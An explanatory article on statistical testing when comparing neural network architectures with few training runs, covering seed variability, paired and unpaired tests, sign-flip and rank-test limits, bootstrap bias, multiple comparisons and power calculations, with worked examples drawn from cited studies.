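# Statistical Testing with Few Training Runs in Comparisons of Neural Network Architectures

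## How two networks are compared with a handful of runs

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights by feeding the network examples and correcting its errors in many small steps. The network's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each layer computes, and how the layers connect. A researcher who proposes a new architecture usually claims that it scores higher on some test than an existing network, the baseline. But training involves chance, so repeating it with the same network and settings gives a different score, and one score per network is not enough to tell whether the new design is better or was just lucky in training. The usual remedy is to train and evaluate each network several times and apply a statistical test to the two sets of scores. Each complete training and evaluation is called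 a run. Coakley and Gundersen (2026) report in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* that most studies make three to ten runs per network. They made 100 runs in each of 186 experiments.

### What varies between runs, and what a seed fixes

Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in shuffled order. Many training procedures add further randomness, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. The program draws all these random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, and one starting number, the seed, determines the generator's whole sequence.

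Small differences at the start of training can persist to the end. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image classifiers on the same data in the same order, and disturbed one copy in each pair. Changing a single weight at the very beginning was enough to make the two copies reach different solutions, meaning that a blend of their final weights performed worse than either copy. The same disturbance had much less effect when made half a percent of the way through training.

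The effects of different sources of chance overlap, so they do not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports five language-model runs for each way of varying the seed. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error that training minimises) was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the two effects were independent, together they would have given about 0.0105. A standard deviation from five runs is a rough estimate, but Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, saw the same overlap in image generators, which had a third source of chance, the noise injected during training. They also retrained one network 24 times with all three sources fixed. The spread in image-quality score fell from 0.44 to 0.05, and the remaining spread came from rounding differences between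 processors working in parallel.

The code determines which sources of randomness a seed controls. In *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026), one call at the start of each run sets both the initial weights and the data order. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the initial weights and the dropout but not the shuffling, so runs with all three seeds saw the data in the same order and the reported spread left out variation from data order. A seed also doesn't guarantee a repeatable result. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, reran six trainings on the same laptop and got the same weights bit for bit, but according to the documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026), the widely used training library PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across software releases or between types of processor.

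Two different architectures share even less randomness under a common seed. A network with an extra layer draws more random numbers for its initial weights, which may shift every later draw from the same generator. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes this problem for simulations and recommends keeping the randomness that the competitors share in separate streams from the rest.

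### Five runs of each network

In this invented example, a proposed network and a baseline are each trained five times, with seeds 1 to 5, and reach these accuracies on a test set.

| Seed | Baseline (%) | Proposed (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 92.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 91.4 | 91.9 | 0.5 |
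| Standard deviation | 0.505 | 0.453 | 0.200 |

The standard deviation measures how far single runs scatter around their mean. For the baseline, the squared distances from 91.4 add up to 1.02. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 0.255, and the square root of that is 0.505. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. It is 0.226 for the baseline and 0.202 for the proposed network. More runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly the same, because repeating the training recipe doesn't make its results less variable.

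The proposed network leads by half a point. To judge whether chance alone could produce this lead, a test starts from the null hypothesis that the two networks have the same mean accuracy over all possible seeds. The unpaired t-test treats the ten runs as unrelated and divides the difference in means by its standard error, √(0.226² + 0.202²) = 0.303, which gives t = 0.5 / 0.303 = 1.65. If the null hypothesis holds and scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with equal spread, t follows Student's t distribution with 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom. The p-value, which is the probability under the null hypothesis of a difference at least this large in either direction, is 0.14.

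By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the difference significant when p is below 0.05. If the networks do not differ, rejecting is a false positive, and the threshold keeps the rate of these errors at 5% as long as the test's assumptions hold. One common assumption is that results are normally distributed, which five runs are too few to check. Normality is often a fair approximation but sometimes a bad one. Coakley and Gundersen found substantial departures from it in 2 of 28 image-classification distributions and 37 of 94 time-series forecasting distributions.

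### When pairing helps

The table has a feature that the unpaired test ignores. Seed 2 was good for both networks and seed 3 was poor for both. A paired t-test removes this shared luck by working only with the five differences. Their standard deviation is 0.200 and their standard error 0.200 / √5 = 0.089, so t = 0.5 / 0.089 = 5.59, now with 4 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.005. The same ten accuracies have gone from inconclusive to strong evidence. (The figure leans on the normal assumption: an exact test that only flips the signs of five differences cannot go below 0.0625, as *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) points out.)

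Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the rule behind this. With n seeds, pairing lowers the variance of the estimated difference by 2/n times the covariance of the two scores, which grows with how closely they rise and fall together from seed to seed. In the invented table, the correlation is 0.92. Reassigning the proposed network's scores among the seeds, so that seeds 1 to 5 give 91.2, 91.9, 92.3, 92.3 and 91.8, lowers the correlation to 0.04. The mean difference is still 0.5, but its standard error is now 0.297, the individual differences range from −0.2 to 1.5, and p is 0.17.

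That is slightly worse than the unpaired 0.14. Sharma treats pairing as harmless when the correlation is zero. This is true of the variance, but with five seeds the paired test has 4 degrees of freedom and the unpaired test has 8, so t must exceed 2.78 instead of 2.31 to reach significance. The higher threshold hardly matters with thirty seeds. A negative correlation would make the paired test worse still.

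In real comparisons, scores from runs that share a seed are sometimes strongly correlated and sometimes barely correlated. Sharma compared two tax policies in a simulated economy over 22 shared seeds and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99, probably because the seed largely decided which kind of fiscal regime the learning settled into. Reveron-Fonseca compared a network with memory and one without over 30 shared seeds, and the scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 percentage points. If the scores were uncorrelated, their differences would have a standard deviation of about 12.0. The published interval for the mean difference implies about 12.2, so sharing seeds gained almost nothing. This is unsurprising given the result of Kwok and colleagues, because changing the architecture is a far larger disturbance than changing one weight, although their experiment did not measure whether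 scores stay correlated. A researcher has to choose the paired or the unpaired test before seeing the scores, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false positive rate above 5%.

Pairing works best when the proposed network starts out as a copy of the baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) tested a small change to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words. The change removes one component of the attention output through a gate that starts at zero, so both networks compute the same thing at the first step. For each of eight seeds, they trained both networks from the same initial weights, on the same text in the same order. The change lowered the loss by an average of 0.0029 nats (the unit of the loss). The differences had a standard deviation of 0.0018, which gives t = −4.67 and p = 0.0023.

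### What a p-value does not mean

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the two networks are equally good, so a p-value of 0.14 does not mean there is a 14% chance that they are. Even a tutorial by the Flowers team that is sound on most points makes this mistake. It explains significance as a less than 5% chance that the true difference is zero "under H0", but H0 is the null hypothesis, under which the difference is zero by definition.

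How often a significant result is wrong depends partly on power, the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Power rises with the number of runs and the size of the difference, and falls as scores vary more between runs. With the spread in the invented example, an unpaired test on five runs per network would detect a true half-point difference only about 30% of the time. Suppose researchers try a hundred new networks, of which ten are better than the baseline by half a point and ninety are no different from it. The test would detect about three of the ten. With a threshold of p < 0.05, it would also flag four or five of the ninety as better or worse than the baseline. About 60% of the significant results would then be false.

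Low power also explains why a large p-value is not evidence that the two networks perform equally well. The unpaired test above gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 1.2 points for the difference, so the data are consistent with both no gain and a gain of more than a point.

The p-value also doesn't show whether a difference is large enough to matter. Judging that requires the effect size, which is the size of the difference either in natural units (half a percentage point) or relative to the scatter. Relative measures need care because they depend on which spread is used. The invented difference is 1.04 standard deviations when divided by the spread across runs, but 2.5 when divided by the spread of the paired differences. Basavaraj and Kumar's effect is 1.65 on the paired scale, although the change is only 0.0029 nats. The improvement was consistent across seeds, but someone using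 the model might not notice it. Krishnamachari advises reporting the difference in natural units first, then its interval, and the test result last.

### Fifty tests instead of one

Comparisons of architectures usually involve more than one test. Researchers may measure both networks at five time steps and ten levels of noise, which makes 50 comparisons. If the networks do not differ anywhere and the tests are independent, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of no false positives is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 92%, and the expected number is 2.5. If a paper highlights two noise levels at which its network performs significantly better, both results may be false positives.

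Tests on the same trained networks are not independent, because a run that does well at one noise level tends to do well at the next. The chance of at least one false positive in 50 tests is then usually below the 92% for independent tests, and would be 5% if all 50 tests were identical. The expected number of false positives is still 2.5, but they tend to cluster at neighbouring noise levels, where they can look like a pattern.

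Statisticians mainly control false positives across a family of tests, the set of tests they correct together, by limiting one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when there are none. If 20 of 50 comparisons are significant and one of those 20 is a false positive, the share is 5%, and the false discovery rate is the average of such shares over hypothetical repetitions of the study. Controlling the family-wise error rate is suitable when a single false positive would invalidate a claim. Controlling the false discovery rate, as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does, allows a few errors in a long list of results but gives more power to detect true differences. The two rates are equal when there are no true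 differences, because every significant result is then a false positive.

Neither rate accounts for tests that the researchers ran but left out of the family, or for metrics and cut-offs they chose after seeing the results.

### What to ask of a comparison

Three questions settle how far a comparison with few runs reaches, and the attention experiment shows how much can hang on each.

The unit of analysis, or what counts as one independent observation, is whatever the researchers drew afresh each time they repeated the experiment. Ten thousand test images scored by one trained network are still one run. Basavaraj and Kumar repeated the training eight times, with a different seed each time. They also trained a control network whose change acted along randomly drawn directions, but they kept those directions the same for all eight seeds. Their finding that the proposed change beats the control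 therefore rests on one set of random directions.

The paper reports three p-values for its trained networks but corrects for multiple testing as if there were only one, so the corrected value, 0.0023, equals the uncorrected one. Multiplying it by three would give 0.007, which is still significant, but a p-value of 0.03 would not have remained significant after the same correction.

Eight new seeds support a claim only about further trainings of the same recipe, in which a model of 51 million parameters is trained on 400 million tokens (word pieces) from one collection of web text. Running more seeds cannot show whether the gain would hold in a model fifty times larger.

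## Three runs per network

Basavaraj and Kumar trained each of their networks with eight seeds, but many researchers can run only three. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) proposes a protocol for deciding whether to claim a gain of one or two percentage points from three runs each of a baseline and a variant. The protocol never allowed the claim in Du's experiments, which Du considers the right result for gains that small. With three seeds, however, the protocol cannot allow a claim for a gain of any size.

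### The protocol

The protocol is a paired comparison. The researcher trains the baseline and the variant with the same three seeds and keeps only the three differences in test accuracy.

The bootstrap estimates how uncertain the mean of the three differences is. It draws three values at random from them, putting each one back before the next draw, averages the three, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the averages form an interval for the true gain. Du uses a refinement called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), which adjusts the cut-off points for bias and skew.

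The sign-flip test assumes that if the two networks do not differ, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The program flips the signs at random, and the p-value is the share of sign patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Du allows a claim of improvement only if the whole BCa interval is above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05.

Du tried this on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-10N (the same photographs, with human labelling errors in the training set) and AG News (news headlines in four categories). In six comparisons, Du changed the training in ways expected to add between half a point and two points. Some of these changes used only label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. Others combined it with stronger random alteration of the images or random deletion of words.

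| Data and change | Gain in a single run | Mean gain, 3 seeds | BCa 95% interval | Sign-flip p | Unpaired t-test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 2.29 | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing and alteration | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, smoothing | 1.88 | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N, smoothing and alteration | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
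| AG News, smoothing | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, smoothing and word deletion | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

Five of the six intervals lie above zero, but no sign-flip p-value is below 0.24, so none of the six gains passes the protocol. The two gains on headlines pass the unpaired t-test. Du concludes that t-tests on three runs are too optimistic and that the protocol guards against over-claiming.

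The table cannot show which of the two is right, because nobody knows the true gains. Du did not measure the effect of label smoothing over many more seeds, so each refusal may be a correct decision or a missed improvement. Du also ran two comparisons with identical baseline and variant to measure false positives, but each pair of runs used the same seed and reached the same accuracy, so every difference was exactly zero. Any method would pass that check, including the unpaired t-test, which gave p = 1. A real check would give the two copies different seeds and repeat the comparison many times.

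### Why the p-value stops at 0.25

A small pilot study in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) has numbers that can be worked by hand. Its three paired differences are 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, which add up to 0.070. Each sign can be plus or minus, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, and their sums are 0.070, 0.066, 0.004, 0, 0, −0.004, −0.066 and −0.070. Two of the eight are as far from zero as the observed sum, so p = 2/8 = 0.25. No other three differences could give less, because the all-plus and all-minus patterns always count. With n pairs the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ. (Du's values of 0.24 are this same 0.25, estimated from randomly drawn patterns.)

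The sign test, which counts only how many differences are positive, has the same limit. Unpaired rank tests such as the Mann-Whitney test have a different limit. They rank the scores of both networks together and count how many ways of dividing the scores between the networks would separate them at least as clearly as the real division. Six scores can be assigned to the two networks, three each, in 20 ways. In two of these, every score for one network beats every score for the other, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. With n runs per network, it is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n scores out of 2n.

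| Runs per network | Paired sign tests | Unpaired rank tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0022 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.0002 |

*Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* tests a method that saves computation by skipping the weight corrections for training examples whose loss has settled. In the main experiment, the method was less accurate than full training in all three seeds, by 0.35, 0.02 and 0.18 points. It also skipped more than half of the corrections in every seed, an average of 53.6 percentage points more than full training. The exact sign test gives p = 0.25 for both the small loss in accuracy and the large saving. The paper lists 72 such comparisons, and every p-value is either 0.25 or 1, the only two values that a sign test on three non-zero differences can take. The paper points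 this out and calls none of the results significant.

A test whose smallest possible p-value is below the significance limit can still have low power. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with eight test cases, corrects its own earlier description of the smallest p-value as a statement about power. That value describes only how finely the test can measure. With eight cases, a sign test is significant only if all eight agree, since seven against one gives 0.07. The sign-flip test also uses the sizes of the differences, so it can be significant when one case disagrees. If that case has the smallest difference, p is 4/256, or 0.016. With six pairs, even the sign-flip test needs all six differences to have the same sign. If the true gain equals one standard deviation of the differences, that happens only about 35% of the time.

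Unpaired rank tests can also miss real differences with five runs per network, even though their smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0079. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared its training method with four baselines on five seeds each and, in one noisy setting, found no significant difference. With fifteen seeds, p was below 0.002 against every baseline. A simulation based on the original five seeds estimated the power to detect a 1.5-fold difference at 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen.

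### Is it safe never to claim a gain?

Du sensibly argues that the default should be to draw no strong conclusion when evidence is weak. But a rule that never declares an improvement avoids false positives only because its result doesn't depend on the data. It rejected a gain of 0.3 points and would also reject a gain of 30.

The protocol needs at least six seeds to accept a gain, because with five the sign-flip p-value cannot fall below 0.0625. Du's statement that the protocol becomes less conservative and can detect moderate effects with five or more seeds is therefore misleading. A researcher who follows this advice and adds two pairs of runs to the original three still cannot get a gain accepted.

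Readers may take "not significant" to mean "no different". Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, observe that claims of equal performance often rest on a non-significant difference between two or three runs. To support such a claim, the researcher has to set a margin in advance, the largest difference that would not matter, and then show that a confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. In their example, the margin was 0.01, and two methods for training an image model differed in score by less than 0.006. With two runs of each method, the chance of passing the equivalence test was about 3%. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would require twelve runs of each.

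Du mentions a looser rule that would accept a gain if either condition held. With three seeds, this rule relies on the bootstrap interval, which is too narrow. Drawing three values from three with replacement has 27 equally likely outcomes. One of them picks the smallest difference every time, and its probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, is more than the 2.5% that an ordinary bootstrap interval cuts off at each end. The ordinary interval therefore runs from the smallest of the three differences to the largest. BCa can move the ends inwards but never outside the range of the data, as Owen (2025) notes in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*. In three rows of Du's table, the lower end equals the gain from the single run. If the differences are symmetric around their true mean, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the true mean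 at most 75% of the time.

With three seeds, one of Du's two conditions is too easy to meet and the other is impossible. A better default is to publish the three differences and make no claim about significance. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) does roughly this with four seeds. It notes that a sign test could not reach 0.05 even if all four seeds agreed, lists the result for each seed, and presents its bootstrap intervals as describing how well those four runs agree.

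### What the t-test assumes

The t-test has no such lower limit. For three paired differences, its two-sided p-value is 1 − t/√(t² + 2), which falls below 0.05 once t exceeds 4.303 and approaches zero as t grows. In Du's last row, the published mean and interval imply that the three differences were 0.76 and two values between about 1.05 and 1.3. A paired t-test on these gives p of about 0.02, while the sign-flip test gives 0.25. Du says the t-tests are optimistic partly because they ignore the pairing, but here the gain is also significant under a paired t-test.

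The extra evidence comes from the assumption of normality. The three differences lie close together and far from zero, which rarely happens if differences follow a normal distribution with a true mean of zero. But suppose the new network beats the baseline by about one point in 95% of runs and loses by 19 points in the other 5%. Its average gain is then zero, yet 86% of the time all three runs will show similar gains of about a point, and the t-test result will probably be significant. Three differences are too few to show whether the distribution has such a tail.

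The sign-flip test also depends on an assumption, that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no true gain. This is guaranteed if the two networks have the same distribution of scores, but not if they only have the same mean. In the example of the collapsing network, a sign-flip test with six seeds would be significant about 74% of the time. Owen cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage showing that no useful confidence interval for a mean exists without some assumption about the distribution. Deciding which assumption is believable for the networks being compared takes evidence from outside the three runs. Normality, for instance, is a much safer assumption for image classifiers than for time-series forecasting, judging by Coakley and Gundersen's experiments with 100 runs.

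The t interval works even with three runs if their results are normally distributed. In Owen's simulations, it contained the true mean 95.01% of the time with three normally distributed values, but 90% of the time with ten values from a strongly skewed distribution.

The early-stopping paper prints t intervals next to its sign tests, and the intervals show a contrast that the sign tests do not. The interval for the saving runs from 52.9 to 54.3 points, while the interval for the change in accuracy runs from −0.59 to 0.23. The paper is less careful when it describes two other accuracy differences as real because their intervals exclude zero. It reports 24 accuracy intervals, and about one of these would exclude zero by chance if all the methods were equally accurate.

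### How little three runs reveal about the spread

A valid t interval is wide when there are only three runs. Its half-width is the sample standard deviation times the critical value of t divided by √n, which for a 95% interval with three runs is 4.303/√3 = 2.48 standard deviations. In the pilot study, the differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. Their mean is 0.023 and the interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so it includes zero even though all three differences are positive.

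Much of this width comes from how poorly three runs estimate the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where s is the measured standard deviation and σ the true one. With 2 degrees of freedom, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.0506 and 7.38. The 95% confidence interval for σ therefore runs from √(2/7.38) = 0.5 to √(2/0.0506) = 6.3 times s.

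| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval for a mean, in measured standard deviations | 95% range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.7 to 1.8 |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval. If the researcher knew the standard deviation in advance, the two extra runs would narrow the interval by only about a quarter, since √3/√5 is 0.77.

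The uncertainty in a three-run standard deviation carries over to anything computed from it. On another dataset, the early-stopping paper reports a saving of 1,522 standard deviations, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 240 to 2,900. That hardly matters for a saving so large, but it matters a great deal when a researcher uses a small pilot to decide how many runs to make. Knopov and Shvai based their estimate of twelve runs on a standard deviation from two runs of each method, and they calculate a 95% range of 4 to 3,542 runs. Krishnamachari suggests a pilot of about ten seeds for this purpose.

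### Twice the standard deviation

Some researchers use a rule of thumb instead of a formal test. In *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026) trained networks to compress the outlines of inkjet droplets into a few numbers and reconstruct the outlines from them. They added a term to the training loss that keeps similar shapes close together in the compressed form. They trained every network with three seeds and called a difference significant only if it was more than twice the pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of the two variances.

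Requiring a gap of at least two pooled standard deviations is equivalent to a t-test. The standard error of a difference between two means of n runs is the pooled standard deviation times √(2/n), so with three runs per network, a gap of two pooled standard deviations gives t = 2/√(2/3) = 2.45 and, with 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.07. The rule is slightly looser than the conventional 5% threshold, which would require a gap of 2.27 pooled standard deviations. The same two-standard-deviation gap gives p = 0.013 with five runs per network and about 0.0003 with ten, so the rule cannot simply be carried over to a larger study.

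One result in the paper falls just between the two thresholds. In filling in missing frames of a droplet film, the network without the extra term had an error of 0.0784, and the network with it had an error of 0.1005. The gap is 2.2 pooled standard deviations, which is enough for the rule, but the t-test gives p = 0.053. The error also varied much less from run to run without the term (standard deviation 0.0029) than with it (0.0138). Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

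The rule is easiest to overinterpret when it finds no significant difference. The paper tried five ways of measuring the distance between shapes, and none of 52 comparisons with its standard choice reached significance. The abstract says that the choice proved immaterial, but the methods section says more cautiously that three seeds can establish the absence of a large effect, not the absence of any effect. "Large" here means very large, because the true gap would have to be about 2.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of passing the rule.

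The same table contains better evidence for their conclusion. Three of the five distance measures rank neighbouring shapes identically, so they produce practically the same training problem. Networks trained with these three still scored between 0.829 and 0.875 on a clustering measure, which shows how much averages over three seeds can vary when the training problem barely changes. Networks trained with the two measures that do differ scored 0.818, just below that range, and 0.839, inside it.

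### Very large gaps

The main finding about droplets is a much larger effect. The clustering measure is the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement with a reference grouping and 1 for perfect agreement. Adding the extra loss term raised the network's score from 0.063 (standard deviation 0.059) to 0.781 (standard deviation 0.049). The gap is 13.2 pooled standard deviations, which gives t = 16.2 and p of about 0.0001. An unpaired rank test on the same six runs could not give a p-value below 0.1.

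The t-test is the better guide here, for reasons that don't depend on its exact p-value. The pooled standard deviation has only 4 degrees of freedom, so the true standard deviation could be up to 2.9 times the estimate. Even then, the gap would be 4.6 standard deviations, which ordinary seed-to-seed variation cannot plausibly explain. The same reasoning applies to the computation saved by early stopping, where the saving would still be about 28 standard deviations if the true standard deviation were 6.3 times the measured one.

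Three runs can also show that a gap is large only by luck. Hashemi and colleagues counted the faulty shapes produced by networks trained with two of the distance measures. The counts were 13 and 2 with the first seed, which looks like a sixfold improvement, but 33 and 23 with the second and 12 and 18 with the third.

Three runs cannot rule out occasional training failures, however large the gap between the networks. Three successes in a row are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

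## Five runs against five in reinforcement learning

An unpaired t-test or rank test can reach significance with five runs per network, and researchers in deep reinforcement learning settled on about that number in the 2010s. In this kind of training, a network called the agent chooses actions in a game or simulation and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. The agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, so early luck affects everything it later learns from, and scores vary widely between runs. Most of the studies below compare training algorithms instead of architectures, but the same statistical methods apply.

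### One algorithm split in two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm, TRPO (trust region policy optimization), ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Only the random seed differed between runs. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves, which plot reward against training time, within each group. The two average curves were far apart, and a two-sample t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

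The t-statistic and p-value don't match because each is an average over the whole learning curve. A single test with t = −9.09 and 8 degrees of freedom would give a p-value of about 0.00002.

Henderson and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they chose the split, which can affect whether the difference is significant. Of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, about six would usually give a significant difference in a t-test at the 5% level. For ten typical values from a normal distribution, putting the five best in one group and the five worst in the other gives t of about 4.2 and p of about 0.003. An average t of −9 is even more extreme. The ten runs probably fell into two clusters, or t was very large at some points on the curve.

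Henderson and colleagues conclude that varying the seed is enough to "create statistically different distributions". But all ten runs came from one distribution, so the result is a false positive. One example cannot show how often a comparison of five runs against five gives a wrong result.

Another of their experiments is closer to a comparison of architectures. They changed the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input, in the network that chooses the actions. In the original TRPO code, replacing tanh with ReLU raised the average HalfCheetah score over five seeds from 1,939 to 3,041. The standard errors were 140 and 161, so t is 5.2 and p is about 0.001. In a second implementation of TRPO, the same replacement changed the score from 834 to 784, with standard errors above 300. The first result is strong evidence that ReLU improves the score in the original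 code, but little evidence that it does so in general. More seeds would not resolve the disagreement between the two implementations, because it comes from the code.

### One algorithm under two names

A year later, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, presented a comparison of two algorithms called Algo1 and Algo2. They trained each with five seeds on the same simulated runner and scored every run by its average reward over the last 100 evaluation episodes. Algo1 did better, and the difference was significant by both Welch's t-test (p = 0.031) and a bootstrap interval for the difference, which ran from 259 to 1,564 points of reward.

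Algo1 and Algo2 were the same program, a standard implementation of an algorithm called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). The true difference was zero.

A test at the 5% level should give a significant difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm once in twenty tries. Colas and colleagues measured how often this happens in practice. They took 42 runs of one version of DDPG, drew two groups of n runs at random, tested the difference between them, and repeated this many times. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time and Welch's test somewhat more than 5% of the time. They suspect that Welch's test exceeded 5% because the distribution of scores had two peaks.

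The bootstrap's excess false positives would occur even with normally distributed scores. Resampling n values treats them as the whole population, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), or 0.89 for five runs. The bootstrap also cuts off its interval at about 1.96 standard errors, while the t-test requires 2.31. Together, these make a difference significant whenever t exceeds 1.75, which happens 12% of the time by chance with 8 degrees of freedom. The same approximation gives false positive rates of 18% with three runs per group, 8% with ten and 6% with twenty.

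### Which test to use

In a second study, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests. They drew samples from normal, two-peaked and skewed distributions, and from 192 real runs each of two newer algorithms, SAC and TD3. To measure false positives they gave both distributions the same centre, and to measure power they moved them apart. For normal distributions whose means differ by one standard deviation, four of the tests had this power:

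| Runs per algorithm | t-test | Welch's t-test | Mann-Whitney | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The bootstrap looks the most powerful only because it yields too many significant results, whether or not the differences are real. With twenty or more runs per algorithm, the choice of test hardly matters.

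Colas and colleagues found that switching to a rank test such as Mann-Whitney, as researchers often do when scores do not look normal, can produce more false positives. When one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, with equal medians, the Mann-Whitney test gave far too many false positives, and the rate rose as they added runs. The test detects any tendency of one group to rank above the other, which can exist even when the medians are equal. One such case is a comparison between a dependable baseline and a new architecture that occasionally fails to train. The two t-tests did better, but their false positive rate still reached about 10% in some comparisons with a skewed distribution, even with many runs.

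The study's warning against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs seems to apply only to its own program. An exact permutation test on two runs against two cannot give a p-value below 1/3, so it can never be significant, yet the study reports a power of 0.46 for it. The code probably leaves out the observed grouping when it counts groupings for the p-value. A correctly programmed permutation test keeps its false positive rate at or below 5% with any number of runs, if the two distributions are identical when there is no true difference.

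Their main recommendation is to use Welch's test with a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, when normality is in doubt. With few runs, a stricter threshold greatly reduces power. For five runs per network and a true gap of one standard deviation, lowering the threshold of an ordinary t-test from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the power from 0.29 to 0.10.

Colas and colleagues also propose a rule for comparing whole learning curves. Suppose researchers test the difference at 100 points in training and decide beforehand to claim an improvement if at least 50 of the tests are significant. If there is no true difference, a 5% threshold produces five false positives on average. The chance of 50 or more is then at most 5/50, or 10%, because a higher chance would raise the average above five. Halving the threshold to 0.025 lowers the limit to 5%. The argument holds however strongly neighbouring points are correlated,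 but it assumes that each test's false positive rate matches its threshold, which is doubtful with five runs.

### How many runs a difference needs

The number of runs that a comparison needs follows from the standard error. Let σ be the standard deviation across runs, the same for both networks, and Δ the true difference between their means. With n runs per network, the measured difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant, it has to exceed z_α/2 standard errors, which is 1.96 for a 5% threshold. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that, the true difference must be another z_β = 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So Δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

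n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / Δ²

With these values, 2 × 2.80² is 15.7, so each network needs about 16 × (σ/Δ)² runs. Halving the difference Δ quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula assumes σ is known. Estimating it adds about one run per network, so detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 17 runs per network.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to language models trained further by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Verma's accuracies had a standard deviation of about five percentage points across seeds, so detecting a gain of five points takes 16 seeds per version, a gain of three points takes 44, and a gain of two points takes 99. Many published gains are about two points, and Verma remarks that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds. With five seeds per version,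 the chance of detecting a gain reaches 80% only when the gain is about ten points.

In one of the book's tables, a five-point gain counts as defensible with sixteen seeds, but the caption gives the number as three. According to the power table above, a t-test on three runs per version would miss a gain of that size about five times in six.

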